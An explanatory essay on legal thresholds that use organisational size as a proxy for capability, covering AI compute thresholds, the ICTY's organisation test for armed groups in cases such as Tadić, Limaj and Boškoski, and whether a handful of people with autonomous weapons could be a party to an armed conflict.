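# Legal and security thresholds that use organisational size as a proxy for capability

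## What size thresholds are and what they stand for

A size threshold is a legal line based on a feature of an organisation, such as how many people it employs or commands, whether it has a chain of command, how much money it takes in or spends, or how much computing power it controls. Governments use these thresholds to decide when the laws of war apply to an armed group, which groups go on a terrorism list, which foreign buyers need a licence for sensitive goods, and which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must publicly account for their safety work. In many of these cases, lawmakers care mainly about capability, meaning what the organisation can do. They use size as a proxy for capability because a barracks or a payroll is much easier to observe.

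### Why the law uses proxies

Many laws use proxies. Speed limits are meant to prevent dangerous driving, but the police enforce a number. A minimum voting age stands for maturity. Schauer and Zeckhauser's *Regulation by generalization* (2007) collects and defends rules of this kind. One example is a Florida law that makes anyone with more than 28 grams of cocaine a trafficker, whether or not anybody saw a sale. Another is the American rule that travellers must report cash above $10,000 when they cross the border. Carrying that much is legal, but the law requires the report because people who do so are much more likely than other travellers to be laundering money or dealing in drugs.

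A rule based on a proxy can be over-inclusive, covering actors its makers did not want to cover, or under-inclusive, missing actors they wanted to cover. A drinking age of 21 is both, because it stops sensible 20-year-olds from drinking but allows 45-year-olds who cannot handle alcohol to drink. DeCew points out the second problem in a review of Schauer's book on rules.

Some courts have struck down laws for relying on a proxy instead of proof in each case. In 1961 New York's highest court struck down a ban on selling magazines without their covers. Shops got refunds by returning the covers of unsold copies, and dishonest ones then sold the rest of the magazine. The judges objected that the statute presumed fraud instead of requiring proof of it in each case. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1973, when it rejected a Connecticut rule that presumed certain students to be non-residents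 and charged them higher tuition. It gave up the doctrine within two years, because almost every statute sorts people imprecisely and the Court could not strike them all down.

Suppose that 99% of the people who break a proxy rule also commit the wrong it is meant to target, and that prosecutors prove the breach to 99% certainty. The chance that a convicted person did not commit that wrong is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or just under 2%. For an offence that targets the wrong directly, it would be about 1%. On these invented numbers, the proxy roughly doubles the error. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept this, but reply that courts already tolerate the same kind of error whenever they rely on eyewitnesses or circumstantial evidence, and that a proxy can also reduce mistakes because it is easier to prove. A lawmaker has to weigh how often the rule errs in each direction and how bad each error is.

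The result of that weighing differs greatly between size thresholds. A company wrongly required to file a safety report loses some staff time, but a state that wrongly classes a criminal gang as a party to a war may kill people it should have arrested.

### Why organisation became a proxy

For most of history, only a large group could kill a great many people or hold out against an army, and its members had to be recruited, fed, armed and directed. The International Law Association's study of the meaning of armed conflict (ILA 2010) listed what a non-state group needs before it can challenge a state's forces: a command structure, training, the ability to recruit, communications and logistics. All of these leave traces that outsiders can detect, such as camps, radio traffic, supply convoys and bank transfers.

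Organisation was also close to a precondition of large-scale harm, not just a sign of it, so size tests rarely missed a group capable of such harm. A size test used alone would still be over-inclusive, because plenty of big organisations are harmless. But a state could leave a handful of people without money or logistics to the ordinary police, fairly confident that they could not fight a war. Radin and Coats (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict*, note that only the coordinated efforts of a group could once produce the level of violence that the law of war addresses. They add that technology had already weakened this link by the time they wrote, because it let fewer people do more widespread violence. If the link keeps weakening, size thresholds should fail mainly by missing small groups that can do large-scale harm.

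### Four families of test

**Armed groups.** International humanitarian law, or the law of war, applies to fighting between a state and a non-state group only if the group is organised enough and the violence is intense enough. An international tribunal set out this test in 1995 in the *Tadić* case. Signs of organisation include a command structure, a headquarters and the ability to plan and carry out operations, according to *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), an opinion paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

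Once a situation crosses the threshold, it is a non-international armed conflict, and different rules on force and detention apply. Prosecutors can then charge war crimes, which require an armed conflict. Pearlstein, in *Armed Conflict at the Threshold?*, describes the traditional view of the classification as a "proxy on/off switch". Under that view, a state may use lethal force as a first resort, without showing an immediate threat, only during an armed conflict.

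**Terrorism designation.** Under title 8 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State may designate a foreign "organization" that threatens American nationals or national security by engaging in terrorism or by retaining the "capability and intent" to do so. The provision sets no minimum number of members, so any size test it contains lies in the word "organization".

*The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the consequences of designation. Anyone under US jurisdiction who knowingly gives a designated group material support commits a crime. The group's foreign members cannot enter the country, and the government may deport some of those already there. The Treasury can order American banks to block transactions that involve the group's assets.

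In export control, a government looks at the end user, the person or body that finally receives and uses an item. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign parties whose activities concern it. The US now also considers computing power. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers break the law if they ship to a listed party or such a data centre without a licence.

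Laws that set size thresholds for AI developers mostly base them on how much computation a developer used to train a model, sometimes together with its revenue or spending. Developers above the threshold have duties that smaller ones don't, such as publishing information about their models, submitting to outside assessment or reporting dangerous incidents.

### Models, agents and compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than hand-written rules. A computer adjusts these numbers by processing huge amounts of text, images or other data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, concentrates on foundation models. These are general-purpose models that take a lot of data and computation to build and can then serve many applications. The most capable of them are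 called frontier models.

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A chatbot asked about a software fault gives an answer, while an agent can read the files, change the code, run it and try something else if it still fails. One person can run several agents at once, so agents matter to anyone who uses headcount to judge what an organisation can do.

Training compute is the computation used to build an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Laws on AI developers have used thresholds such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP (10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time it runs.

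Different people often pay for training and inference. A large company may pay to train a model, while a customer with a credit card pays only for inference, and can run the model on rented machines if the developer has released it for download. A model given more inference compute can work longer on a problem and tends to solve more of it, but a threshold that counts only training compute does not measure that gain. Such a threshold is still useful, because for any fixed amount of inference, the model with more training still tends to do better, as Arnold and Bernardo (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on an early version of the California report.

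### Every threshold is a compromise

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. They sort the possible quantities for AI into four groups and match each with a rule from another field.

| What the line measures | Rule from another field | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
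| The developer | US employers with at most 10 staff are partly exempt from keeping injury logs | Number of employees |
| The cost | US plants that may emit 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant, need a permit | Compute or money spent on training |
| The model | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Score on a test of finding software flaws |
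| The impact | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra duties | Number of commercial users |

(The pollution rule sits oddly under "cost", since tons of pollutant are closer to a measure of harm than of spending.)

All of these thresholds are imperfect. Risk usually rises gradually, but a threshold treats cases just above and just below it differently. Arnold and Bernardo note that driving at 66 miles an hour is little different from driving at 65, yet governments still set speed limits. A more serious problem is that regulators can only use quantities that someone can measure, and the risk itself may not be one of them, so a workable threshold relies on a measurable quantity that leaves out some of what matters.

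How well a threshold works depends partly on when its measure becomes available and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results come only once the model exists, and nobody knows its impact until people are using it. A rule on how to handle training data can therefore hardly depend on the number of eventual users, because the data work is finished long before that number is known. Outsiders may be able to repeat a test, but they need some view into the data centre to confirm a figure for training compute, and they may be unable to establish the amount of training data at all. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that there may be very little visible compliance when a company alone decides whether a rule covers it.

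Arnold and Bernardo would add further questions about a threshold. The most useful is probably how easily a company can evade it. Training compute does fairly well here, since it is hard to build a strong general model without it, but a company could get around it through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one. Arnold and Bernardo also expect any fixed number to go out of date, and think a law should say from the start who will revise it and how.

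The California report's main advice is to start from the rule's purpose. If the aim is to protect start-ups, headcount or revenue may be the right measure. A rule against misuse of a dangerous capability should be based on tests for that capability, and a rule about disruption across society should be based on how widely people use the model.

### The three jobs of a size test

That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because a single size test can serve up to three purposes that require different thresholds.

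One use of size thresholds is to estimate capability. American law treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important and has the Federal Reserve supervise them more closely. Assets on that scale are reasonable evidence that a bank can do great damage to the financial system if it fails.

Another purpose of these thresholds is to identify a collective that can bear duties and answer for breaking them. The law of war places obligations on the parties to a conflict, and each party has to make its members obey them. The ICRC reasons that this takes a certain degree of organisation. A crowd of rioters may do terrible things, but nobody in it can order the rest to spare prisoners.

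The remaining purpose of size thresholds is to spare small actors a burden they cannot carry. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from the record-keeping duties of federal wage law. The reason is that paperwork is a heavier burden for a small shop than for a chain, whether or not the small shop treats its workers better.

AI may make size a less reliable estimate of capability without undermining the other two purposes of size thresholds. If agents can do planning, programming and coordination that once took a staff, a small group might match what only a large one could do before. Whether this has happened, and for which kinds of harm, is an empirical question. Even if it has happened completely, five people with powerful machines still need some way to bind one another to rules before the law can treat them as a party to a war. A start-up of four still has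 no compliance department, although its agents might take over some of the paperwork, which would weaken the argument for sparing it.

The requirement that armed groups be organised shows why it matters to distinguish the purposes a threshold serves. Radin and Coats find three traditional reasons for the requirement: to exclude individual or private action, to reflect the fact that serious violence used to need a group, and, most importantly in their view, to make sure that the group can comply with the law. If serious violence becomes easier to commit, only the second reason is weakened. A lawmaker who dropped the requirement because it no longer tracked firepower would also lose the means of identifying groups that can comply with the law.

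A threshold that exempts small firms may exempt the AI developers that matter most. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general developer-level thresholds for this reason. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly influential models as a small entity, and observe that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also count as relatively small by conventional measures such as headcount. The same threshold could cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI, making it both under-inclusive and over-inclusive.

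One can test what an existing threshold stands for by supposing that a group of five could do everything a group of a thousand can, and asking whether the five should still fall below the line. The answer is no for the bank rule and yes for the injury log, where the paperwork would be as heavy as before. For the law of war, it depends on whether anyone among the five can make the others obey.

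## Deciding whether an armed group is organised enough for the law of war

Lawyers classify a fight first by who is in it. If two states use armed force against each other, the law of war applies immediately, however small the clash. If one side is a rebel army, a militia or a gang, the law applies only if the group is organised enough and the fighting is intense enough. The treaty article underlying these rules mentions neither criterion.

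### Common Article 3, *Tadić* and the stricter Protocol

Common Article 3 has the same wording in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It covers an "armed conflict not of an international character" on the territory of a member state, but does not define "armed conflict". It obliges "each Party to the conflict" to follow minimum rules, including bans on murdering or torturing people who take no active part in the fighting. According to Gaggioli's *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group* (2018), lawyers derive the organisation criterion from the word "Party", which they take to mean an organised actor.

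The governments that negotiated the Conventions considered much stricter tests and dropped them. The US delegation wanted to require that the rebels have something like a state, with a civil authority governing people in a definite territory. Australia wanted to require either that the government had recognised the rebels as belligerents or that the United Nations had put the dispute on its agenda as a threat to peace. Radin and Coats note that many states found the final text's vagueness useful because they were reluctant to admit that a conflict existed.

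The formula that courts now use dates from 1995. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY, had to decide whether it could try Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for war crimes. Its judges held that a non-international armed conflict exists if a government and an organised armed group are engaged in "protracted armed violence", or if two organised armed groups are. The second half filled a gap. The drafters of Common Article 3 never discussed a war between armed groups with no state involved, as Derejko, in *Identifying NIAC Series* (2026), points out. (NIAC is the usual abbreviation for a non-international armed conflict, and the series is a set of online essays about Derejko's book on identifying them.)

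Despite the word "protracted", later judges have cared more about how intense the violence is than how long it lasts. RULAC's *Non-international armed conflict* (2017), an entry in an online guide to the world's armed conflicts, lists the factors they consider: the number of clashes, casualties and fleeing civilians, the weapons each side uses, how far the fighting has spread, and whether the government has sent in the army instead of the police.

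That last indicator is open to abuse, because a government could send tanks against a gang and then cite the tanks as proof of a war. *Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification of situations of violence*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, proposes that a state's use of its army should count only if the police could not have coped.

Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty that adds more detailed rules to Common Article 3, sets a stricter test. It applies only if the armed group is under responsible command and controls part of the country's territory firmly enough to carry out "sustained and concerted military operations" and to implement the Protocol. The treaty does not cover fighting between armed groups, and it binds only states that have ratified it. In 2016, Radin and Coats listed India, Iraq, Israel, Pakistan, Syria and the United States among those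 that had not.

In practice, a lawyer applies the *Tadić* test first and turns to the Protocol only if the situation meets that test. The second step matters less than it used to. Derejko argues that most of the Protocol's rules now bind everyone as customary law, and that only a few still depend on the treaty, such as those on amnesties after the fighting and limits on the death penalty.

### Five groups of indicators

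In *Boškoski* (2008), the ICTY drew together its earlier rulings on how to tell whether an armed group is organised. According to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski*, Tarčulovski led armed men into the Macedonian village of Ljuboten in August 2001, where they shot at ethnic Albanians, set houses on fire and mistreated the people they captured. Boškoski was the interior minister at the time. The attack could be a war crime only if Macedonia was in an armed conflict, so the judges had to assess how organised the ethnic Albanian rebels fighting the government were.

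The judges sorted the evidence into five groups:

- a command structure
- the ability to carry out operations in an organised way
- logistics, such as supplying weapons and training recruits
- discipline and the ability to apply the law of war
- the ability to speak with one voice, for instance in ceasefire talks

None of these indicators is required. A group can qualify without uniforms, a fixed headquarters or territory, and no court has said how many indicators are enough. Radin and Coats still think there is a minimum, citing a passage in *Boškoski* in which the judges wrote that a group's leaders must be able to exercise some control over its members so that the group can carry out the basic obligations of Common Article 3. Radin and Coats also suspect that the usual indicators describe more organisation than the law requires, because judges tend to have a state's army in mind.

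A group can count as organised even if it does not obey the law of war or want to. RULAC describes the question as whether the group has the capacity to obey the law, and the *Boškoski* judges would not infer from a pattern of violations that a group was unable to comply. If repeated violations were enough to show incapacity, a group could avoid being bound by the law of war by violating it.

### The Kosovo Liberation Army on trial

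*Limaj*, which the ICTY decided in 2005, shows how judges weigh this kind of evidence. Fatmir Limaj and two other men faced charges of murder, torture and cruel treatment at a prison camp that the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an ethnic Albanian guerrilla force, ran in the village of Llapushnik in 1998. Their lawyers argued that the KLA was too disorganised to be a party to an armed conflict. The headings below come from *Boškoski*, a 2008 case, but the evidence in *Limaj* fits them well enough.

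| Group of indicators | Evidence for the KLA's organisation | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Command structure | A General Staff appointed zone commanders, who generally followed its directions | The General Staff had no fixed base and met irregularly |
| Organised operations | KLA units closed two main roads to the city of Peja, and one unit went to help another that expected an attack | An assault on the town of Rahovec apparently began without the General Staff's approval |
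| Logistics | The General Staff ordered a supply line for weapons from Albania, and most recruits got some training | Some commanders took only recruits who brought a gun, and some units signalled with gunshots |
| Discipline and ability to apply the law | The KLA had written regulations and a programme for military police | Human Rights Watch researchers documented no case of the KLA punishing its own troops |
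| One voice | A spokesman dealt with the press, and KLA representatives met European diplomats | Zone commanders occasionally put out statements without the General Staff's knowledge |

The judges concluded that the KLA was an organised armed group before the end of May 1998, but much of the evidence supporting this is from later. The KLA appointed its spokesman on 11 June, its soldiers were receiving the regulations by the end of June, and the meetings with diplomats took place in the second half of July. In May it had a General Staff, the beginnings of a supply line and of a system of zones, and a military police force that may have existed only on paper. It had also held its own against Serbian forces. The judges treated the KLA's ability to fight in so many places as a further sign of organisation, and their conclusion about May depends heavily on it.

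The defence argued for a tougher test, under which an armed group would at least have to understand the principles of Common Article 3, be able to teach its members the rules and have some way of punishing breaches. The judges held that "some degree of organisation" was enough, because the criterion serves only to separate armed conflict from banditry, short-lived uprisings and terrorist activity. They conceded that there was little evidence of discipline in practice. Limaj testified that he could throw a soldier out of his unit but could not stop him from joining another. The judges still treated the KLA's decision to set up a military police force as clear evidence that it was becoming a disciplined army.

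The judges also had to explain why outsiders could not work out who was in charge of the KLA. American sources had called its command structure "a mystery". The judges put this down to secrecy, since the KLA was underground and its leaders introduced themselves to foreign envoys by number instead of by name. That explanation is fair for the KLA, because there was also evidence of a hierarchy from witnesses and documents. It would be dangerous as a general rule, because courts could use secrecy to explain away a lack of organisation in almost any group.

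Intensity was easier to prove. From late May to late July, armed clashes broke out every three to seven days on average, over a growing area. The Yugoslav army estimated in mid-May that the KLA held about 30% of Kosovo, and by late June neighbouring Montenegro had 11,500 registered refugees. The defence objected that the Serbian forces aimed to drive Albanians from Kosovo rather than defeat the KLA. The judges held that the purpose of the violence was irrelevant, because only intensity and organisation count.

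In *Haradinaj* (2008), another panel of ICTY judges went further, finding the KLA organised even though it had grown largely out of village defence units and had no working disciplinary system. *Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification* accepts that Kosovo was an armed conflict but criticises the judges for picking out features the KLA happened to have without explaining why those features mattered or how much each one counted. That reasoning gives little guidance on a group very different from the KLA.

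The article would also require a group to be able to launch a connected series of attacks and to have some means of holding its members to account. Those means need not exist to enforce the law of war, since a commander who can punish deserters could use the same system to punish soldiers who kill prisoners. International Criminal Court judges have differed on this point. Those in *Lubanga* did not require a responsible command, while those in *Katanga* did require an ability to implement the law.

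### What changes once a group qualifies

Below the threshold, human rights law and ordinary criminal law govern what a state may do. Human rights law still applies once an armed conflict begins, but the law of war affects how it applies. The state gains wider freedom to use lethal force and more power to detain. It may intern people for security reasons without the full court review required in peacetime.

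The organisation criterion matters especially for targeting. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. On the prevailing view, which Gaggioli describes, a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target for as long as the membership lasts, even while at home. A minority of lawyers reject this and would treat such members like any other civilian who fights. If the prevailing view is right, a government that classifies a loose network as an organised armed group can turn many people into targets at once.

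So it matters who counts as a member. The ICRC counts only people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the group that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. This includes a commander who plans attacks and a recruit trained for a suicide bombing that has not happened yet, but not recruiters, financiers, propagandists or cooks. Critics think this is unfair, because a cook in a state's army is a lawful target. Gaggioli sides with the ICRC because there is little military need to kill cooks, and is more worried about weak evidence. A few nights in a terrorist guest house or visits to an extremist mosque should never be enough to justify killing someone.

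For a war crimes charge, prosecutors must also connect the crime to the conflict. This was simple in *Limaj* because KLA members ran the camp, which opened after they took Llapushnik and effectively closed when the KLA lost the gorge there.

Rebels do not gain a right to fight when the law of war applies to their conflict. A government that captures them does not have to treat them as prisoners of war and can prosecute them merely for having taken up arms. But the group itself now has duties under Common Article 3, and an international court can try its members for breaches.

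### Should the test be flexible?

Governments have often denied that they were in an armed conflict, and Gaggioli gives Russia's position on the Chechen rebels as an example. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, some governments have had a reason to claim that they are in one, because the law of war has looser rules on killing and detention than peacetime law. According to Radin and Coats, humanitarian lawyers once wanted a broad definition of armed conflict so that Common Article 3 would protect more people, but now often see peacetime human rights law as the better protection.

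*Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification* argues that too many situations now count as wars, including the American drone strike that killed the al-Qaeda cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. It also quotes the other side. Peter Margulies, a legal scholar who favours a more flexible test, has written that under human rights law "terrorists have a greater opportunity to operate with impunity", and that the law of armed conflict gives them less freedom to act. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the scale of major terrorist attacks makes the rules of war a better fit than the rules of policing.

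Margulies may well be right that policing rules leave terrorists more room, but those rules also protect everyone whom the state might mistake for a terrorist. A state's wish for fewer restrictions has no bearing on whether a particular group is organised. Scale doesn't determine that either. Islamic State plainly qualified in Iraq and Syria in 2014, when it had perhaps 31,000 fighters there, a central chain of command, and records of their salaries, duties and leave. Al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent is a loose collection of militants that carries out assassinations and hijackings. It can do terrible damage, but the article does not regard it as an organised armed group. Gaggioli also does not find enough evidence that al-Qaeda as a whole has a command that controls its cells around the world, and calls it "an aberration" to equate such networks with organised armed groups.

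A better argument for flexibility is that a group below the threshold has no clear duties under the law of war. The article replies that the same classification that binds the group also lets the state kill its members, which is a strong point. It adds that many scholars now think armed groups have human rights obligations anyway, but this is weak because the idea is still in dispute. When the facts are unclear, the article would presume that human rights law applies. This seems sensible, because soldiers under policing rules may still shoot to stop an imminent threat to life, and a government that has been too cautious can reclassify the situation later but cannot undo a killing.

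### Groups made of cells

Many armed groups today consist of small cells under a loose common leadership. Each cell's commander makes most of its decisions, and the central leaders have no reliable way to discipline the fighters. No single cell is organised enough to be a party to a conflict, but together the cells may fight battles that no police force could handle. If the law of war does not apply, soldiers have to follow policing rules during those battles.

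Such a group can still qualify if its leaders have operational command. In military usage, this means the authority to give missions to subordinate commanders, deploy their units, move forces between them and decide how much tactical control to delegate. A cell may choose its own target and method of attack, as long as it is carrying out a mission from the leadership. Leaders with that much authority can usually also set a common strategy, issue shared rules and arrange weapons and recruits, so the group would show most of the usual indicators.

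The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol II supports this reading, explaining that a responsible command need not resemble the hierarchy of a regular army. But it also calls for leaders who can impose discipline, and this is the requirement a group of cells is most likely to fail.

A coalition differs from a loose alliance of cells because each of its members is an organised armed group that could be a party to a conflict by itself. The ICRC suggested in 2019 that when such groups coordinate their operations, it may be realistic to add their military actions together and ask whether the total is intense enough. When cells join forces for one operation and then drift apart, none of them is organised enough to be a party, and having the same enemy does not make up for that. Only a leadership with real authority over the cells can do so, in which case the law treats them all as one party.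 Without such a leadership, if other parties are already in a conflict, the cells' fighters are civilians who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in it.

The Free Syrian Army was difficult to classify. In 2012, UN investigators concluded that the Syrian opposition was in an armed conflict with the government. They cited sustained operations, access to weapons and money, and local military councils that claimed to lead the fighters in their areas. But the Free Syrian Army apparently never built a working central command. *Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification* suggests that it may be better to regard it as a network of smaller groups that shared a name and a cause. In that case, a lawyer would have to examine each group separately.

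Those who want to include decentralised groups often treat intense violence as some evidence of organisation, because months of heavy combat are hard to sustain unless somebody is obtaining weapons and coordinating units. RULAC accepts this inference, and the *Limaj* judges relied on it. The article on over-classification argues that a group must satisfy each criterion separately, however intense the violence is.

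Heavy fighting is useful evidence of organisation when a group hides its structure. It shows that someone can supply and direct fighters, but not that anyone could stop them from shooting prisoners. Inferring organisation from heavy fighting also assumes that large-scale violence takes many people, which may not be true of a small group with autonomous weapons.

### Adding up the violence of criminal groups

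A group that fights for profit can be a party to an armed conflict if it meets both criteria. Putting a cartel on a terrorism list does not affect whether it qualifies. The criteria are hard to apply in parts of Mexico, Brazil and Colombia, where several heavily armed criminal groups fight the state and one another at the same time, and often nobody can say with confidence which of them was behind a given attack.

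The standard method compares the state with one group at a time. Suppose four gangs are attacking the police in the same province, and the police could cope with any one of them but not with all four. Under this method there is no armed conflict, even though the police have lost control.

Chiara Redaelli, a research fellow at the University of Geneva, addresses this problem in Articles of War's *Identifying NIAC Series* (2026) by proposing to add the gangs' violence together under strict conditions. Only violence against the state counts, so turf wars between gangs do not. Each gang must be organised enough on its own. Their combined attacks must also exhaust what ordinary law enforcement can do, a standard Redaelli takes from Derejko's book.

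If three of the four gangs are organised and their attacks together overwhelm the police, the state is in an armed conflict with each of those three, but it must still treat members of the fourth as ordinary criminals. Redaelli expects such cases to be exceptional, because gangs in these places often fight each other more than the state.

Derejko finds much of this compelling, since the number of groups makes no difference to a police force they have overwhelmed. But courts usually judge a group's organisation partly by how intensely it fights, and a combined total doesn't show that for each group. The fourth gang's attacks also wear the police down, and it is unclear how anyone could subtract them to find out whether the other three gangs' attacks would have been enough. This is a serious objection because the method is supposed to help where attacks are hard to attribute, and investigators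 need it less when they can separate the gangs.

Other scholars take more extreme positions. Jann Kleffner would count all the violence in a continuous area and period, even when the groups are fighting each other. The article on over-classification argues against adding violence together at all, because the total could include isolated crimes. When a foreign state intervenes on the side of rebels, international courts classify each relationship separately, and the article argues for treating armed groups the same way.

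Derejko would let a lawyer combine the violence and organisation of several groups only when they belong to a single party. One group must have authority over the others equivalent to operational command, the same relationship that can hold a group of cells together. Evidence could include joint planning, shared communications, obedience to the same ceasefires, and flows of weapons or money. Some of this is ambiguous, since two groups that run an operation together may only be helping each other. A payroll, unit roster or casualty list would be better proof, but governments tend to find those in positions they have captured, after they have had to decide which rules to fight under.

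## Applying the armed-conflict test to a handful of people with autonomous weapons

Radin and Coats ask whether a group of five, with no payroll or unit roster for investigators to find, could be a party to an armed conflict if autonomous weapons did most of its fighting. Once switched on, these weapons can find, select and attack targets without further human input. In their hardest case, the five are able to obey the law of war, and the fighting is intense enough to count as an armed conflict. The opponents' violence counts towards that intensity, so the five would not have to do all the damage themselves.

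In 2016, Radin and Coats wrote that only a few states could afford to develop autonomous weapons, and admitted that their analysis was partly hypothetical. They expected armed groups to make cheap versions from commercial technology. Some of this has happened. Baj writes in *Non-International Armed Conflicts And New Technologies* that Hamas and Hezbollah have used midsize military drones based on Iranian models, and hobby drones are cheap and easy to turn into weapons. But both groups are large, and their drones add to manpower instead of replacing it. Baj also gives no example of an armed group whose drones choose their own targets.

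The ICRC (2026) says autonomous weapons are already used against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that limits on where they are used and what they target are loosening.

### Which reasons for requiring organisation survive

One traditional reason for requiring organisation was that serious violence took a large group. It doesn't apply to these five.

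A party to the conflict still needs to be able to obey the law. Five people may find this easier than five thousand, because a leader can watch four subordinates in person. But they would struggle with duties that take a lot of labour. Common Article 3 requires the parties to collect and care for the wounded, and five people could not do this for the hundreds their machines could injure. Many guerrilla forces would also struggle with this duty, so it probably doesn't disqualify a group of five.

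It is harder to say what remains of the aim of excluding private violence. "Private" cannot refer to motive, since the *Limaj* judges held that the purpose of the violence was irrelevant. Radin and Coats also reject an argument from the old ban on private wars. That ban rested on the idea that only people with a state's authority could fight in a war between states, and rebels never have such authority. Only the requirement that a party be a collective remains. Five people who share a plan and divide up the work are to some extent a collective, but it is unclear whether that is enough to make them a party to a war.

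### Fewer layers of command

A group that relied on autonomous weapons would have less of almost everything that courts look for in an armed group. Machines can scout and share what they find, so some of the coordination can be programmed. They don't need food, pay or barracks. They could staff a roadblock or keep people out of an area, so the group could control territory with far fewer fighters. It could also recruit less and do without tiers of junior commanders.

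Radin and Coats conclude that using autonomous weapons would change how courts read the *Boškoski* indicators, but would not by itself prevent a group from counting as organised. A leader with no supply convoys can still order the others to spare prisoners, and a shorter chain of command may make the order easier to enforce. Their conclusion seems right, since none of the indicators is compulsory.

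Proof would be a bigger problem. The *Limaj* judges had evidence of zone commanders, written regulations and a spokesman. With a group of five, the only evidence of a working command might be the members' messages to each other, which a government is unlikely to have when it must choose between police rules and the rules of war.

### From thousands of members to five

Radin and Coats do not give a firm answer on numbers. The case for counting the five as a party starts from the purpose of the intensity criterion, which is to apply the law of war when ordinary law enforcement fails, and law enforcement can fail as badly against five people as against five thousand.

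Radin and Coats doubt that the drafters of Common Article 3 imagined five people as a party to a conflict. They think a group needs a somewhat sophisticated structure to qualify, and that without this condition the organisation requirement becomes "close to meaningless". They add that some states would resist treating so small a group as a party because those states have long feared making rebels look legitimate.

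The drafters deliberately left the threshold vague, so their expectations are weak evidence. The fear about legitimacy is weaker still as a legal argument, since Common Article 3 provides that applying it does not change the parties' legal status. There is also a precedent involving a group much larger than five people but far smaller than an army. Baj cites a 1997 case about an attack by 42 armed people on an Argentine army barracks. The fighting lasted about 30 hours, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that it had crossed the threshold of a non-international armed conflict.

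The more serious worry is that the organisation criterion would become meaningless. Almost any gang of five has a boss, so if a boss who can give orders is enough, almost any such gang would meet the criterion and only the intensity of the violence would be left to test. But if the five do not count, violence on the scale of a war stays under police law, and the people responsible have no duties as a party to a conflict. Radin and Coats do not resolve this dilemma.

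They may overstate how much of the criterion would be lost. Even a low bar would exclude a mob, a set of strangers who happen to attack the same target, and anyone acting alone. It would no longer exclude small groups, but those without powerful weapons would fail the intensity test anyway.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

The five might also fail to qualify because they had given up control of their weapons. Fighters must distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions to spare them. A commander can check that an attack meets these rules before launching a weapon, but if the weapon stays active for days, refugees may start using the road it monitors. If the weapon can't adapt and nobody can redirect it, the group may be unable to follow the rules.

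Radin and Coats think this could stop a group from counting as a party, but only if the group used such weapons very widely. A few reckless launches would violate the law without showing that the group was unable to obey it.

This answer would reward a group for releasing weapons it could not control, by letting it escape the law of war. The *Boškoski* judges rejected much the same reasoning when they refused to treat a group's violations as proof that it could not comply. It seems better to look at the decision to launch. Five people who can hold their weapons back can comply with the law, even if they can do nothing after the launch.

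### Whether wrecked machines count like casualties

Courts consider both deaths and destruction when they assess the intensity of fighting, but have not said how much weight each deserves. This has mattered little while the two occurred together. If machines fight machines, they could cause a great deal of destruction but few deaths.

Radin and Coats see a problem whether or not the test counts a destroyed drone as equal to a death. If it does, a battle between cheap, replaceable objects could start an armed conflict, and the state could then lawfully kill people for belonging to the group. If human life counts for more, violence that once crossed the threshold might no longer do so. They expect this second problem to matter only in narrow circumstances, because it assumes that the machines don't kill more civilians as they replace soldiers.

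One option is to treat wreckage only as evidence of whether the police can cope. A thousand drones wrecked over a city whose residents dare not leave home would be strong evidence that they cannot, even if few people had died, whereas the same number in an empty desert would be little evidence either way.

Baj has the opposite worry, that new weapons will keep serious violence below the threshold. The American drone strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in 2022 reportedly injured nobody else in the building. The cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 lasted weeks and hit banks, ministries and the parliament without directly killing anyone. Baj considers two ways of measuring intensity and rejects both.

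The simpler method is to count battle deaths, as conflict researchers do, with cut-offs as far apart as 25 and 1,000. Baj objects that the count is often uncertain, that it would delay protection until enough people had died, and that precise weapons or cyberattacks might never kill that many.

The other method is based on the state's behaviour. An armed conflict exists once a government uses military force that policing rules would forbid. Baj likes that a government could not then deny a war while fighting it. But the method cannot be applied when armed groups fight only each other, or when a state can no longer send its forces.

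Baj would instead ask whether the attacks compromise fundamental human rights that peacetime law cannot protect. Under this approach, a cyberattack or drone attack that broke a dam, killed several people and destroyed nearby houses might be intense enough. Baj concedes that this inquiry could be slow and that somebody would still have to decide which rights count.

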